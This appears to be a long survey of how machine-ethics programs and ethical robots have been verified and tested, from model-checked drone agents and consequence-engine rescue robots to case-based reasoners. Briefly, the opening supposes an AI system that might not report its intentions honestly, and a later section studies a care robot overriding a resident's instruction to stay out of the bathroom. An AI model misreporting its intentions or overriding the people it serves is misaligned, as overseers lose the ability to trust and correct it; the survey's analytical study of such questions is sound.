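Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hope to use the same tests on AI systems that don't run on logic. That requires knowing what a system intends, because two cars could make the same swerve towards a dog, one to save a pedestrian and the other because it had learned to like killing dogs. They think a complete black box can't be verified this way. Asking such a system about its intentions would mean relying on it to report them honestly.

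Another way to handle uncertain principles is to assess a situation by several of them. *The HERA approach to morally competent robots* (2017) describes HERA, a software library by Felix Lindner, Martin Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel that does this. Its principles include double effect and utilitarianism, which judges actions by their overall consequences. A prototype robot called IMMANUEL uses the library. If the principles conflict, a robot can hesitate and ask people what they think is right.

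Disagreement between principles is a useful warning signal that few ethics programs have. In the loop case, a utilitarian rule approves turning the trolley and double effect forbids it, which would flag the case as difficult. But all the principles use the same causal description, which a person writes. If that description omits the loop, both principles approve and the robot gets no warning. HERA's designers meant it as a practical toolkit for building robots, so its value doesn't depend on how it scores against human judgments.

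### A pilot that ranks its emergencies

Model checking can cover cases that nobody has listed one by one, which none of these demonstrations attempted. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied it to ETHAN, a language for programming the agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. A longer journal article followed in 2016. The agent normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, and the team assumes that these plans are ethical. When no plan applies, or one has failed, the agent requests new ones from a separate planner.

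Each new plan comes with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate. A general ranking puts harm to people as the worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The builders turn this into a more specific ranking for each phase of flight. The agent picks the plan whose worst concern is least serious. If two plans tie, it compares their less serious concerns.

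The team modelled three emergencies after talking to a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the fuel runs low and the agent has to choose between a field with power lines, a field with people in it and an empty public road. It picks the road. In another, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up on the runway. Runway lights are on both sides, a member of staff has strayed onto the ground to the right, and a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. The planner offers three routes, and the agent turns left:

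| Route | Concerns at risk, with their rank (4 is worst) | Ranks in the printed program |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) | 4, 3 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) | 4, 2 |
| Continue straight on | Manned aircraft (4) | 1 |

The program listing that accompanies the example reverses the order of the ranks, as the last column shows. The team defined a higher number as a more serious violation. An agent using the listed ranks would therefore continue straight towards the manned aircraft, because the worst concern on that route has a rank of only 1. The team reported that the agent decided to turn left, so the reversal is most likely a mistake. But a model checker could still have correctly proved that an agent with those ranks always follows its policy.

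The rankings also have a smaller mismatch: damage to the aircraft is worse than damage to property in the general ranking, but less serious than damage to airport hardware in the brake example. This doesn't affect the decision, but again the checker could not have found it, because it uses only the specific ranking.

Dennis and colleagues checked only the third emergency, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head-on and turning right, as the rules require, doesn't help. The planner then produces three more plans. Turning left breaks the rule about turning right. Returning to base risks a collision with another aircraft. An emergency landing carries the same risk, could also hit objects on the ground, and breaks the rule about staying above 500 feet.

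The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so each plan could succeed or fail. For each of the four concerns, it checked a statement of this form: if the selected plan violates the concern, then every other untried plan violates something from a list of concerns at least as serious. All four statements were true. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

That world is small, and the right order (turn left, return to base, then land) is easy to work out by hand. The emergency landing always comes last, so the two statements about the concerns that only it violates have no better plan to rule out. The check is still useful because the tool ran the actual program instead of a simplified copy. It could have exposed a sequence nobody thought to test, in which a programming error made the agent retry a failed plan or skip the better of two plans.

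Dennis and colleagues conclude that "the agent will always make the most ethical choices". More exactly, the agent always picks the plan whose label ranks highest among the plans it has received. The team hard-coded the planners and the labels for these examples. Suppose the planner doesn't know that a second member of staff is crouching beside the runway lights on the left. The label for turning left covers only the aircraft and the lights, so the agent turns left. The verified property is still true, because it concerns the agent's beliefs about its plans.

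The labels also leave out probability. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person counts the same as a near-certain hit, and both are ranked as worse than the certain destruction of a power line. A human pilot would probably take the tiny risk. This is an unrepresented case because the difference can't be expressed in the program's vocabulary, so adding more states to the search wouldn't reveal it.

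### A hole in the middle of a grid

An agent that predicts the consequences of its own actions wouldn't need someone to label them by hand. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) checked a module that makes such predictions, called a consequence engine. For every available action, it simulates what would happen to the humans and the robot. It keeps the actions that are least bad for the humans and, among those, the ones least bad for the robot. Winfield's team had already tried such an engine on small physical robots.

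Model checking needs a finite world, so the team rebuilt the experiment on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot can move in a straight line to any square in one step. Two simulated humans each have a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The prototype took less than a week to produce.

The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because sometimes the hole is between the robot and the human who needs help. The team therefore checked the weaker statement that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen into the hole. This was true for both humans.

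They also calculated that the first human never falls into the hole, while the second falls in 72% of the time, even though the weaker statement is true for both. The robot begins by moving to the far corner, the closest it can safely get to its goal, and from there the hole blocks its way to the second human. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can't detect that a harmless move now will make a rescue impossible later.

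I would not call this a failure of model checking, since the search exposed the problem and even put a number on it.

 

The team then tested the engine independently of any particular world by giving it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four, and the checker covered every one. It proved, among other things, that the engine selects an action that puts a human in the hole only if all the other actions also do.

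The proof covers every combination inside the model, far more than the 18 cases of MedEthEx, and no set of examples could have given the same assurance. But the model treats each outcome as either present or absent, so an action never involves more than one human collision. The design allows for several people and adds up their scores. In the original experiment, Winfield's team suggested a score of 10 for falling into the hole and 4 for a collision. With those scores, bumping into three people scores 12, while letting one person fall scores 10. The engine would choose the lower-scoring action and let the person fall, although another action puts nobody in the hole, and the proved statement would be false.

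Adding a third human to the model would reveal this quickly. Dennis and colleagues list other limits that are harder to remove. The engine treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, and it can only be as good as its simulator. It also takes its ethical priorities from outside and can't derive them from more basic principles.

### Who checks the specification?

The people who build these systems would regard that last limit as part of the design. ETHAN's agent chooses its actions, but others write its ethical policy. Dennis and colleagues wanted to give aviation regulators evidence that an aircraft follows a stated policy, so the regulators could concentrate on the policy itself. Bringsjord and colleagues likewise express no preference between ethical theories and offer technology to enforce whichever code people select. They advise against putting robots into life-or-death situations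 if nobody can state the governing principles in clear English.

This is a sensible division of labour, and other branches of engineering work the same way. A proof about braking software, for example, isn't expected to show what the speed limit should be. The division also makes disagreements easier to locate, because once a proof has ruled out programming errors, people who dislike a verdict can look at the ranking or the labels. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues build on this idea by putting the ethical reasoning in a separate layer that can be verified. They describe most earlier implementations as initial proofs of principle, which is a fair description of those discussed above.

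This division of work succeeds only if someone also checks what the proof assumes. An aviation authority writes the Rules of the Air and revises them after accidents. No such authority wrote or revised ETHAN's ranking of harms, and nobody tested the planner's labels against real emergencies. The normal plans need checking too. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) says that ETHAN uses its ethical reasoning only in exceptional circumstances and assumes that earlier testing or verification has ensured that ordinary operation is ethical.

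*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) argues that asking the people affected what they value doesn't guarantee a correct system, and that what one should want to prove about an ethical agent is still an open question. In the grid, for example, most people would probably have approved the requirement "The robot rescues anyone it can reach" before they learned about the 72%.

Unfamiliar surroundings are even harder to handle. ETHAN's builders assumed that the designer knows every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. As a next step, they proposed that an aircraft entering an unknown context could query a local software agent about which concrete outcomes count as, for example, harming people there. The labelling would then draw on better knowledge of the place, but the aircraft would still depend on the answer being correct.

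More recently, researchers have addressed the gap through validation, as Dyoub and Lisi did with the reference model for their care robot. The approach has few precedents. In their review, Dyoub and Lisi discussed only three earlier projects that had both proposed an ethical machine and formally evaluated it. The newest was the consequence engine from 2015.

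## What happened when robots had to act on the rules?

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) had already run the consequence engine that Dennis and colleagues checked on a five-by-five grid, using small wheeled robots called e-pucks. When one stand-in for a person headed for a hole, the robot intercepted it every time. When two did, the robot saved neither in 14 of 33 runs, even though its rule was to put human safety first.

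### A hole, and one or two people to save

The arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres and contained a square "virtual hole", 60 centimetres wide, that existed only in the software. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H, which played the human, could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole. A could therefore save H only by driving into its path and making it swerve.

Every half second, A's software went through the same steps:

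1. It took the current position and heading of each robot.
2. It simulated about 30 possible destinations for A, each for ten seconds ahead, on the assumption that H would keep going straight at the same speed.
3. It scored the destinations. Those near A's goal scored well and those in the hole scored badly. If the simulation showed H in danger, a stronger term favoured destinations that brought A closer to H.
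4. It sent A towards the destination with the best score until the next round.

The number 30 comes from the simulator's speed. It ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or 30 futures of ten seconds each.

| Robots playing humans | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | A avoided the hole every time |
| One | Not reported | A rescued H every time |
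| Two | 33 | Both rescued in 3 runs, one in 16, neither in 14 |

In the last row, which converts the published percentages into runs, A rescued at least one robot in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In the other two rows, "every time" is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs there were.

### Why the robot dithered

In the two-person trial, H and a third robot, H2, started at the same distance from the hole and drove towards it. In one run that Winfield and colleagues show in detail, A detected the danger to both after 5.7 seconds. At 7.6 seconds it still had not settled on either, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance. It then turned round and drove to its own goal. *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield's 2014 blog post about the experiments, shows another failed run in which A dithered.

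The engine kept no record of what A had been doing half a second earlier. It scored every destination from scratch, and when H and H2 were in equal danger, it scored moving towards either one about the same. A slight movement by any of the three robots could make it favour H in one round and H2 in the next. A therefore tried to rescue both and reached neither in time. It had time for nine or ten evaluations between detecting the danger and missing its chance.

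The successful runs were mostly luck. The rule could not break a tie between two robots in danger, but the robots' starting positions and times always varied slightly, so the engine sometimes detected the danger to one of them first. A then went to rescue that one, and rescued the other as well if there was time left.

Making the engine re-evaluate less often would have caused other problems, because H never drove in a perfectly straight line and the frequent updates corrected A's predictions as it got closer. A needed to keep updating its route to H without reconsidering whether to rescue H or H2.

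Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for choosing between the two people but left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to let programmers rank people, but a robot could stick with whichever person it turned to first without ranking anyone. Doing so would probably have saved somebody in many of the 14 failed runs.

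A proof about the rule alone would not have revealed the dithering. The rule requires A to pick the action that is least bad for the humans at that moment, and A could do so in every round and still save nobody. Dennis and colleagues later proved properties of the engine on its own, but those proofs also cover only one choice at a time, and the failure came from a series of choices.

A model that includes movement over time can expose such a series, but it needs realistic delays. The robot on the grid crossed any distance in a single step, so it could not get stuck halfway between two people. It never lost both of them, whereas the e-puck often did. The starting positions and movements also differed, so the delays may not explain the whole difference.

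Bremner and colleagues, including Dennis and Winfield, acknowledged that the grid's probabilities were very different from those in the experiments. They concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model of ethical decisions from code tightly embedded in a larger program.

Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* quotes a suitably modest description of the e-puck, in which the robot can take account of one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions, but may not choose the right action overall. Winfield never claimed that the e-puck was ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept.

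### Humanoid robots and Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to two Nao robots, the small humanoid type that the Andersons had used for their medication reminder. They programmed one with Asimov's three laws: protect humans, obey them unless that would harm a human, and protect yourself unless that conflicts with the other two. They chose the laws as a familiar test code and did not claim that robots should follow them.

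The experimenters designated one of the arena's two tables as dangerous. The robot used the direction of the "human's" gaze to infer which table the "human" was walking to. About once a second, the robot compared up to five destinations for itself: the two tables and three points along the "human's" predicted path.

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| The human stands still, and the robot's goal is the dangerous table | Went to the safe table |
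| The human stands still but orders the robot to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| The human walks towards the dangerous table | Blocked the human, then went to its own goal |
| The human orders the robot to the safe table, then walks towards the dangerous one | Blocked the human, then obeyed |

Vanderelst and Winfield plotted five runs of each of their four experiments and reported the intended behaviour in all four. The code stayed the same throughout, and only the goals, the orders and the dangerous table changed. This is decent evidence that the priorities worked in that arena.

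The test gave the robot more time than it would have had with a real person, though. The robot could walk at about 8 centimetres per second and the human stand-in at about 3. An adult walks roughly forty times faster than the stand-in and would have reached the table before the robot had finished its second round of simulations.

The software also had a safeguard against switching back and forth. It changed the robot's destination only if the best option beat the next best by at least 0.2 on its scale of desirability. This might have helped the e-puck once it had set off towards one person. But a robot that had not yet set off towards either might carry on with its errand, because neither rescue would beat the other by 0.2. Vanderelst and Winfield never put a second person in the arena, so their experiments don't show whether the margin would have stopped the dithering or led to worse behaviour.

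### Adding a proof to the trials

Vanderelst and Winfield's software combined everything into a single number for each option, which made its decisions hard to explain and verify. Bremner and colleagues replaced the number with logical rules that compare options one law at a time. They repeated the four situations with small changes and added a fifth. For each situation, they describe one run that they call representative of several. They don't report how many runs they did or whether any failed, so the results show that the design can work but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

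When the robot set out to stop the human, it misjudged the walking times and arrived from the side instead of waiting in the human's path. It kept updating its plan and still managed to stop the human. The team had also allowed for such errors by making the robot treat anything within a metre and a half of the dangerous table as too close, although the danger zone extended only one metre.

In the fifth situation, the team added a rule for cases where the human is still far from danger. If two plans are otherwise equally good, the robot should prefer the one that gives it more time to wait at the meeting point. The robot did get onto the human's path before the human arrived, but it stopped the human much closer to the danger than before.

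The human came closer to harm partly because of the new rule and partly because of a smaller safety threshold. The team had cut the threshold from 1.5 metres to 1 metre to make the rule fit into the small arena. In the earlier rescue, both suitable meeting points were within the robot's 1.5-metre threshold, so it picked the one further from danger. With the 1-metre threshold, both points counted as safe enough, so the waiting rule decided between them.

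For the proof, the team used model checking to feed the decision module every combination of inputs. With two options, the check of each law covered 1,192 states and took less than a minute. With three options, the team gave up after a week. It succeeded only after assuming that preferences are never circular (A better than B, B better than C and C better than A). Each check then covered 1.7 million states and took about three days.

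That assumption matters because a robot with circular preferences would choose nothing. The team supported it with informal proofs, which seems reasonable for comparisons of distances. The checks leave a small gap because they covered at most three options, while the robot compared five in the rescue runs. The team considered three sufficient. If preferences are never circular, the result probably extends to five, but the checker did not prove it.

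The trials could also catch a kind of mistake that a proof might miss. As printed, the formal definitions rank the plan that leaves the human closer to danger as the better one. The robot did the opposite, so this is almost certainly a slip in the notation. If the same slip had been in both the code and the property to be proved, the check could still have passed, but one run in the arena would have exposed the mistake.

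Bremner and colleagues wrote that in an unpredictable world, a proof can't show that an agent always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons. They believed they had built the first formally verified ethical robot, and added in a footnote that this was in a simple laboratory scenario.

### A mediator judged on video

In all these trials, the builders decided what counted as success. Arkin's group asked outsiders about a health-care version of its governor. Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* describes this version, designed for people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can weaken facial muscles, so a caregiver may misread a blank expression, and the relationship may suffer.

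The robot watches the two people talk and intervenes with words and gestures if either of them breaks a rule of acceptable behaviour. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* points out that this governor monitors people, whereas the drone's governor monitored an autonomous system. People may not welcome the interruption.

In 2017, Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati programmed a humanoid robot with these rules and recorded it intervening in several simulated situations. They showed the videos to people aged 60 or over, then interviewed them about the robot's actions and whether its responses were appropriate. Shim writes in *Intervening Ethical Governor* that the team used the answers to evaluate the governor and improve its rules, but does not say how many people took part or how they judged the robot.

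Asking older people was sensible, and their objections could reveal problems the programmers had overlooked. But the viewers were judging someone else's conversation on a screen. A person who approves of a robot telling a caregiver to calm down might not want it to interrupt her own argument with her husband. The staged scenes also couldn't show how often the robot would miss a real insult or mistake an old family joke for one.

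### Bending a rule in a simulated bathroom

A care robot can also do harm by following a reasonable rule for too long. *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-Care Robot Environment* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2023) simulates a robot that follows an elderly resident around the house and records daily activities. The resident goes into the bathroom and tells the robot not to follow. A visit usually lasts about ten minutes, with a standard deviation of five minutes. The problem is how long the robot should wait before going in to check.

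The simulation included three versions of the robot. One always obeys its fixed rules. Another adds up scores for the resident's autonomy, the resident's wellbeing and its own availability, which depends on its battery. The third, rule-bending version starts with the same fixed rules but can override them if expert opinions on similar stored cases support doing so. It retrieves the three most similar cases, and its settings give wellbeing three times the priority of autonomy. Each step in the simulation represents 30 seconds.

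| Situation | Fixed rules | Added scores | Rule-bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident comes out after 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| Resident comes out after 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| 10 minutes, with the robot's battery at 8% | Leaves to charge at step 26 | Leaves to charge at step 1 and again at step 36, returning in between | Leaves to charge at step 26, returns at step 47 |
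| 10 minutes, after three past emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

The fixed-rule robot did worst when the resident never came out, because it would have waited outside forever. The rule-bending robot went in after the resident had been in the bathroom for roughly 15 minutes, and the score-adding robot took more than two hours. Ramanayake and Nallur compared what each robot did and when, and judged for themselves which response was better, without using an overall measure of success.

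They also designed all five situations and deliberately gave the robot an incomplete set of rules. It's true that nobody can write rules for every contingency, but these omissions made it easy for the rule-bending robot to do better. With one more rule, allowing it to enter after 15 minutes, the rule-following robot would have matched the rule-bending one in the second and third situations. The designers had already put that limit into the program's formula for wellbeing, which turns negative once the robot has lost sight of the resident for longer than the average visit plus one standard deviation.

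When the resident was fine but took 20 minutes, the rule-bending robot went in as well. Ramanayake and Nallur count this as a mistake, since it violated the resident's autonomy without any benefit. But the robot couldn't see through the wall, so at step 43, when it went in, it had the same information as when the resident never came out. No rule based on that information could make it enter in one case and stay out in the other. A human carer would knock and ask whether everything was all right, but the robot could only stay outside, go in or go and charge.

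The result for the resident with past emergencies is harder to judge than Ramanayake and Nallur suggest. They count the early entry at step 23 as a success because the robot recognised the higher risk. But the resident had been in the bathroom for only about five minutes, and in this scenario would have come out safely after ten, so the robot again intruded when there was no emergency. A history of falls may well justify entering early, but a resident who has fallen three times might still prefer to use the toilet alone.

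The stored expert opinions probably caused the robot's early entry, because the wellbeing formula doesn't explain it. For someone with past emergencies, the formula makes the score fall more steeply around the 15-minute mark, but it also makes the score higher before then, as if the person were safer. An experienced elder-care practitioner had validated that collection of cases, so the robot's behaviour had at least some support from outside the team. As far as the published account shows, the practitioner did not judge the five results.

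The account of the score-adding robot in the same situation is also odd. The robot supposedly enters the bathroom at step 82, about 25 minutes after the resident should have left. Either the resident stayed longer in that run than the description states, or the robot was checking an empty room.

### What the robots never had to face

The e-pucks and the Naos got their positions from external tracking systems, using reflective markers on each robot, and the dangerous places were already in the software. The only obstacle to perception in any of these robot experiments was the bathroom wall, which was simulated. Winfield and colleagues state that their robot could not respond to changes in its environment because they had programmed its model of the world in advance. The failures they observed were therefore in timing and prediction. The trials did not test whether a robot could recognise a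 hole, a hot stove or a frightened person with its own sensors.

The robots standing in for people also made the task easier. The e-puck stand-ins swerved when something got in their way, and the Nao stand-ins stopped within half a metre of the other robot. A person in a hurry might step around the robot, and a child might treat it as a game. The robot would then have to predict how people react when they notice it is trying to block them, which none of its models covered.

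The robot would also need more ways to help. Bremner and colleagues admit that their method of generating rescue plans doesn't generalise well. It only produces places to stand in someone's way. In the trials with spoken orders, one Nao could say "Go to location A" and the other could understand it. But the robot didn't have the option of calling out "Stop!", which would probably have been a better way to save a person than walking towards them at four centimetres per second.

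## Was any program tested on cases its builders had not prepared?

Yes, but the best examples are programs that compare cases or look up precedents and leave the verdict to a person. MedEthEx and GenEth did well on held-out cases, but their builders had described and scored those cases themselves. For programs that do reach verdicts, the closest thing to a shared outside test is a small set of famous dilemmas, which each program's builders encode themselves.

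An independent test also requires more than having an outsider choose the case. Builders who encode the case themselves can still leave out anything their program's vocabulary can't express, and if they also decide which answer is correct, the outsider has supplied little more than a description of the case.

### Two dilemmas about telling the truth

One outside test dates from 1995, about a decade before most of the programs described above. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a short comparison of them. Five professional ethicists graded the comparisons.

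Truth-Teller follows a tradition called casuistry, in which people judge a case by comparing it with others instead of deducing the answer from a principle. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) justifies avoiding deduction on the grounds that abstract ethical principles "cannot be easily applied in formal, deductive fashion". Truth-Teller therefore isn't a logic-based program, though its input is just as symbolic. It also doesn't reach a verdict.

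For each dilemma, someone enters the person who has to decide, the person who would hear the truth and anyone else affected. They also choose the relationships between these people from about 80 types and enter the possible actions and the reasons for each. Every reason falls under one of four headings: fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit or avoiding harm.

In one of McLaren and Ashley's examples, Victor is a young lawyer whose client needs a complex transaction that he has never handled. Should he tell the client? Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. Should he ignore it? The program compares them in four steps:

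1. It matches reasons that fall under the same heading. Both men have a reason of fairness to speak up, since the client has a right to know about Victor's inexperience and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules.
2. It rates the reasons. Victor's reason of fairness is stronger, because a client places more trust in a lawyer than opposing players place in a coach.
3. It selects the similarities and differences that are worth presenting.
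4. It writes them up in English.

The resulting text gives reasons why Victor has the stronger case for honesty and reasons why Terry does. Victor's client trusts him. Terry would be setting an example for children and has no selfish motive, whereas Victor partly hopes to earn goodwill. The program doesn't recommend what either of them should do.

The comparison also leaves out Sammie's distress, which the encoding includes as a reason for Terry to keep quiet, and possible future harm to the client, which it includes as a reason for Victor to speak. Most people would probably mention both. The program does mention the harm to Victor's client when it compares him with Josh, whom a murderer has asked for a neighbour's address. So the vocabulary was adequate here, and the omission came from how the program selects material.

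The printed rule for rating reasons also has a flaw. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it rates higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none. If one reason has more critical consequences, the other involves more trust, and they are otherwise equal, each is stronger than the other, like the two actions that supersede each other under MedEthEx's rule. This may rarely have mattered in practice, because the program treats dilemmas with very different stakes, such as Victor's and Josh's, as hard to compare.

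### What the ethicists thought of the comparisons

McLaren and Ashley gave the five ethicists 22 comparisons to grade from 1 to 10. The program had written 20 of them, on pairs of cases drawn at random. A graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written the other two. The ethicists knew that the program had written some comparisons and people had written others, but not which ones or how many. They were told to grade the comparisons as they would short answers by undergraduates and to ignore clumsy wording.

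In a separate exercise, they graded five more of the program's comparisons as a set. All five compared Victor's case with some other case.

| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by the program, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Better human text | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Weaker human text | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 5 by the program, all with Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

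The row for the weaker human text follows from the published averages. Two of the program's twenty texts scored higher than that text on all three scales, but the program's average was lower than the human text's on each.

Because the pairs were drawn at random, the builders could not pick ones that suited the program. As in the later test of GenEth, the ethicists also read each dilemma in ordinary words, so they could object to something that the program had no symbol for. This makes the modest grade for completeness more informative than a perfect score on the program's own terms would have been.

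The comparison with people is much weaker because it involves only two human texts, and neither is about a pair of cases that the program had also compared. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge this. They describe the exercise as formative, meaning that it was intended to show what to improve, and they call the program "somewhat successful". They attribute the higher grades in the separate exercise partly to the ethicists understanding the task better by then.

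One of the five graders, the medical ethicist Carson Strong, had published the five-step method for resolving moral problems that McLaren and Ashley hoped their program would eventually support. The panel was therefore not entirely detached from the project, though this connection could have made Strong either more generous or more demanding.

The random pairs were new mainly as combinations, because someone had already encoded both dilemmas in each pair. Several ethicists objected in their written comments that the program treats the facts as fixed and does not consider "what if" questions. A human adviser might ask, for example, whether Victor could bring in an experienced colleague. McLaren and Ashley replied that the program would need a more elaborate way to represent reasons, actions and people. The experts' comments thus exposed a gap in the program's vocabulary that the grades alone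 would not have shown.

The ethicists also disliked some of the matches. The program connected Victor's hope for professional status with his hope for money because both are ways of "producing benefit", and one grader questioned such a loose link. McLaren and Ashley suspected that people normally look for closer matches when they think about a dilemma. A program that relies on categories broad enough to cover nearly every case will find similarities that people consider unimportant.

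### Decisions of the engineers' ethics board

McLaren and Ashley's next program, SIROCCO, used cases from a more authoritative source, the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. The board decides whether an engineer's conduct conformed to the society's code of ethics. McLaren and Ashley (1999) designed SIROCCO to find decided cases and provisions of the code that could help engineers and students analyse a new case.

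If an engineer discovers a dangerous fault in a client's building and the client asks her to keep it confidential, a program like SIROCCO might return the provisions on public safety and confidentiality, along with earlier cases in which the two conflicted, but the engineer would still have to decide what to do. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, notes that SIROCCO avoids moral judgments and only suggests relevant information. Rauch (2025), in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, also describes it as an aid to human decisions.

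Decided cases make good test material because the board wrote its opinions for engineers, not for programmers. Each opinion cites provisions and precedents, so the builders don't have to supply the right answer. A tester can give the program only the facts of a case and compare what it retrieves with what the board cited. In the main test of SIROCCO, published in 2003, McLaren also kept the trial cases separate from the earlier cases that the program searched.

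Someone still had to translate each case into symbols. McLaren and Ashley describe their language for this as "limited but expressive", and they built a web tool to help people enter cases consistently. They also ran an experiment on the first stage of retrieval, partly to test how sensitive it was to small variations in the description of a case. A similar test would have been useful for MedEthEx, since changing one rating by one level reverses most of its verdicts.

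If a slightly different description leads SIROCCO to a less relevant precedent, an engineer can read that precedent and see that it doesn't fit. A user who gets the wrong verdict from MedEthEx has less information for spotting the error.

A test against the board's citations can cover both kinds of unseen case. Most decisions will combine familiar elements in a new way. Occasionally, the board's reasoning will depend on something that the case language cannot express, and the program will probably miss a provision that the board cited. That lowers its score, but so can a careless encoding or a poor search, so somebody has to examine each failure to find the cause.

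The board's cases are also tidier than the situations engineers meet. A written opinion gives the facts somebody judged worth including and leaves out the hundreds of e-mails and meetings around them. An engineer has to select the facts herself before any program can help.

### How many precedents should a program find?

ProEthica, a newer program, works with decisions from the same board. *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) reports a test of its retrieval on 119 cases. A language model turns each written case into a structured description with nine components, including roles, principles and actions. The program can then search for cases that are similar in one or more components, and users can see which entries produced the match.

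The structured methods found the precedents the board had cited three to eight times as often as random selection did. They also did better than a method that compared whole sections of text. These results are good evidence that the structured descriptions capture something the board cares about, and the board had no stake in the program's success.

A multiple of chance can be hard to interpret, though, because the chance rate depends on how many cases the program suggests. Ten cases picked at random from the other 118 will include, on average, about 8% of those a board opinion cites, so three to eight times that rate is between 25% and 68%. If the program suggests only one case, the random rate is below 1%, and eight times that is only about 7%. An engineer would find a program useful if it found 25% to 68% of the cited cases, but would soon stop using one that found 7%.

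The board's citations are also an imperfect answer key. Rauch and Weber say a tool could help because people still search the growing archive mostly by hand. A board that searches this way will miss some relevant precedents, and if the program finds one of them, the test counts it as a mistake. Experts would have to read the program's uncited suggestions to judge which are relevant. In 2025 Rauch was planning a comparison with answers annotated by experts.

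Cases from a real review board also show what a program's vocabulary has to contain. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (2026), a doctoral thesis on ProEthica, includes the order of events among the features that a board weighs. An engineer who reports a cracked beam before a building collapses has behaved very differently from one who reports it afterwards, but a program whose vocabulary lists only "found a fault" and "reported it" would describe both the same way. A builder who invents the test cases might never notice this gap, because the invented cases would probably lack dates too.

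### Models tuned to match a panel

Testing programs that rank actions against outside judgments raises a different problem, because their builders often use those judgments to set up the program. Goodall describes one example, the Metric of Evil, a model from research funded by the US Army. It adds up the evil of each consequence of an action, accounting for uncertainty and whether anyone intended the harm. A panel of experts rates a set of test cases, and the developers adjust the weight of each type of consequence until the model's output matches the panel's ratings.

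Despite their name, these test cases are training cases. Matching them shows that some set of weights can reproduce the experts' ratings, but it is weak evidence that the program would rate a new action as the experts would.

A simplified model with two weights shows why. Suppose it scores an attack by the number of civilians killed and the number of homes destroyed, and the panel judges that killing one civilian is worse than destroying ten homes. Any weight for a death that is more than ten times the weight for a home fits this judgment, so the developers could choose a ratio of 20 or 40. If a commander then compares an attack that kills one civilian with one that destroys thirty homes, destroying the homes is worse at a ratio of 20, and the death is worse at a ratio of 40. The model returns a definite answer either way, although the panel never settled the question.

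That comparison is a new combination. If an attack would destroy a museum with no people inside but full of irreplaceable manuscripts, the two weights can't represent the loss, and tuning them further won't help.

*A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making* (Reed, Petty and colleagues, 2016) ranks military actions by how seriously they violate the ethical principles that apply in the context. The researchers chose principles that philosophers and ethicists consider relevant to military action, and surveyed both experts and non-experts about how the alternatives compare. Surveying both groups is a good idea, because a model could match the general public's judgments while officers and ethicists find its rankings absurd. But agreement with the respondents is evidence of how the model handles new cases only if their answers were not used to calibrate it.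 A new scenario that varies the same principles would test new combinations of them, but to test a case the model doesn't represent, someone outside the project would have to supply a scenario in which a principle missing from the model matters.

The distinction between prepared and unprepared cases is also unclear for programs that learn logical rules. Each example may well have been new to the dialogue monitor that Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi helped to develop, but once the program has learned a rule from an example, that example is a training case. The new rule needs to be tested on further conversations, preferably with real customers, whose questions nobody wrote to suit the program.

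### Famous dilemmas as a shared test

Without a board to supply answers, researchers have mostly fallen back on dilemmas. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls them "whetstones" for validating ethics programs and says that simulating them is the most popular way to evaluate one. If the program resolves the dilemma in a particular way, its builders consider it a success. Nallur lists four that are in common use:

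| Dilemma | Situation | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley problem | A runaway trolley will kill either five people or one | The philosopher Philippa Foot |
| Burning Room | A robot might have to sacrifice itself to save an object, without knowing how much the owner values it | Work on robots that learn from rewards |
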